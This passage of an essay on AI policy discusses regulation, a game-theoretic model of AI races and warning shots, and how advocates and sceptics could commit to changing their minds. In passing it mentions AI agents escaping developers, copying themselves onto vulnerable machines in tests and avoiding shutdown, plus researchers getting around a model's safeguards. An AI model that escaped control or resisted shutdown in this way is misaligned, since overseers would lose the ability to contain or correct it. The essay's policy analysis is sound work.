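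The European Commission can compel companies to answer its questions, and in early December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain chose diplomacy, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). G20 agreements are usually political declarations that no court can enforce. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

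| Measure | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | No | Finalised in August, text withheld |
| American export controls | Yes | Used against two Anthropic models in June, then lifted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | If Congress passes it | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | If Congress passes it | Introduced, with changes promised |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on companies | Investigations reportedly planned |
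| EU product liability law | Yes, on companies | Covers software from 9 December |
| Manchester Compact | Probably not | A British proposal |

All the binding measures in the table were under way before anyone knew about the intrusion. None requires the United States or China to do anything for another state.

### Why a warning shot may not slow a race

A government that sees AI as a race may not want restraint even when it believes the warnings. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by the finance researcher David Tan, explains why with a two-player model. Each player can lead, by deploying an advanced AI system first, or follow. The system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, each player loses D. The leader also bears a deployment cost, I.

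leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the system is 80% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 10 and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
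|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose, yet each would rather lead than follow. A warning shot that doubles their estimate of D makes both leading and following worse, but the advantage of leading stays at 70. If each player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, the warning shot raises that advantage from 170 to 270.

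The most important assumption is that somebody always deploys, so a player who holds back becomes the follower. Suppose instead that when one player waits, there is a probability q that the other waits too, and that both then get zero. The advantage of leading falls to 70 − 200q, so waiting is better if q is above 35%. After a warning shot doubles D, the advantage is 70 − 400q, and the threshold halves to 17.5%, although the incident gives neither player a reason to trust the other.

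Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the gain from moving first. The players in the RAND study choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing. Advocates and sceptics can therefore each cite a model, and which one applies depends on whether the United States and China could still both hold back.

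The other assumptions matter less, but they too fail in some cases. Equal losses are plausible for human extinction, but much less so for an accident that people survive. If a disaster costs the leader 1,000 and the follower 700, the advantage of leading drops from 70 to 10. A warning shot may also convince people that the systems are less safe than they thought. If π falls from 80% to 40%, the advantage falls to 30. The advantage disappears if the follower gets 45% of the prize. Tan acknowledges that the model has only two players with identical losses, but expects the main result to hold with more players.

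Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, the leader would wait as long as is best for both players together only if the follower received about 49% of the prize. Liability would have to equal twice D, and Tan accepts that this is impossible if D is global ruin. A smaller deposit, which a developer would lose by deploying without a safety certificate, would still weaken the incentive to do so. This is somewhat encouraging for sceptics who prefer liability, but somebody would have to hold deposits from both American and Chinese developers.

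Monitoring has a drawback in the model too. It calms the early part of a race because each side can see that the other is far from finishing, but near the end, the side that is behind may see that it is about to lose and rush out an unsafe system.

### Incidents that should move advocates

Advocates often ask sceptics what would change their minds, and should be able to answer the same question themselves. One test case would be an agent that escapes from a Japanese developer and spreads to companies in Indonesia. The developer's monitoring raises an alarm within minutes, Japanese officials order a shutdown that works, and a Japanese court makes the developer compensate the Indonesian victims, all without the involvement of an international body.

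If officials used national law to contain a dangerous AI agent, that would be evidence against the claim that national law cannot contain the danger. Suppose an advocate is 80% sure of that claim, and expects such a success 30% of the time if it is true and 90% if it is false. One success should lower the advocate's confidence to 57%, and three independent successes should lower it to 13%. Advocates would offer other explanations, such as that the agent was weak, the officials were lucky, or the next developer will be in a country with no such law. Some of these might be right, but an advocate who explains away every contained incident is no longer learning from incidents.

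A milder real case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities and suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call. One government had taken two leading models off the world market without a treaty. It could do so because the company was American, but it could not have recalled a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. Scher and Thiergart, who take the risk of human extinction seriously, also accept that the United States might manage with domestic rules for a while if it kept its lead through strict chip controls and very good security.

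Harm done by an international monitoring body would count directly against the fifth level. Thieves might steal its list of where every AI chip is, an inspector might pass a developer's methods to a rival state, or a false alarm might lead it to shut down a model that hospitals depend on. No such body exists for AI, but arms control has a precedent. UN inspectors destroyed large stocks of banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the Security Council replaced the inspection body at the end of that year.

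National bodies can also come under political pressure. In November 2026, unnamed sources told the Associated Press that officials at CAISSI, a US government AI safety centre meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Advocates of an international version should explain what would protect it from pressure from several governments at once.

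### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in 2023, in the study whose sceptics expected that 100,000 deaths would change their estimates very little. For eight weeks, 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics debated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

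The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and said how each answer would change their estimates. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups expected fairly similar things from AI before 2030 and disagreed mainly about what would come later. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for severe harm to humanity. The forecasts date from just after the release of GPT-4, so they show how such people reasoned in 2023 but are a poor guide to what they would say now.

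The study also shows why wording matters. One condition was that evaluators find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Agents have since copied themselves onto vulnerable machines in tests. One person could say this meets the condition, while another could object that nobody was trying to shut the agents down. A useful statement therefore needs a deadline and someone both sides trust to judge the result.

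It also needs numbers for both outcomes. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% and would rise to 1% after the finding cannot consistently give the finding more than a 10% chance, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their present one. It should name a policy as well. For example, a sceptic might promise to support compulsory inspections if agents from two developers cause serious harm under normal safeguards before 2029. In return, an advocate might promise to stop asking for a moratorium if national regulators have contained every escape by then.

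Two opposed groups came close to such a statement in November 2025, when they jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

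Both groups agreed on some policies without settling that question. They supported transparency, audits and incident reporting, and thought that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted governments to get better at tracking the industry and to watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own research, but they did not call for a treaty.
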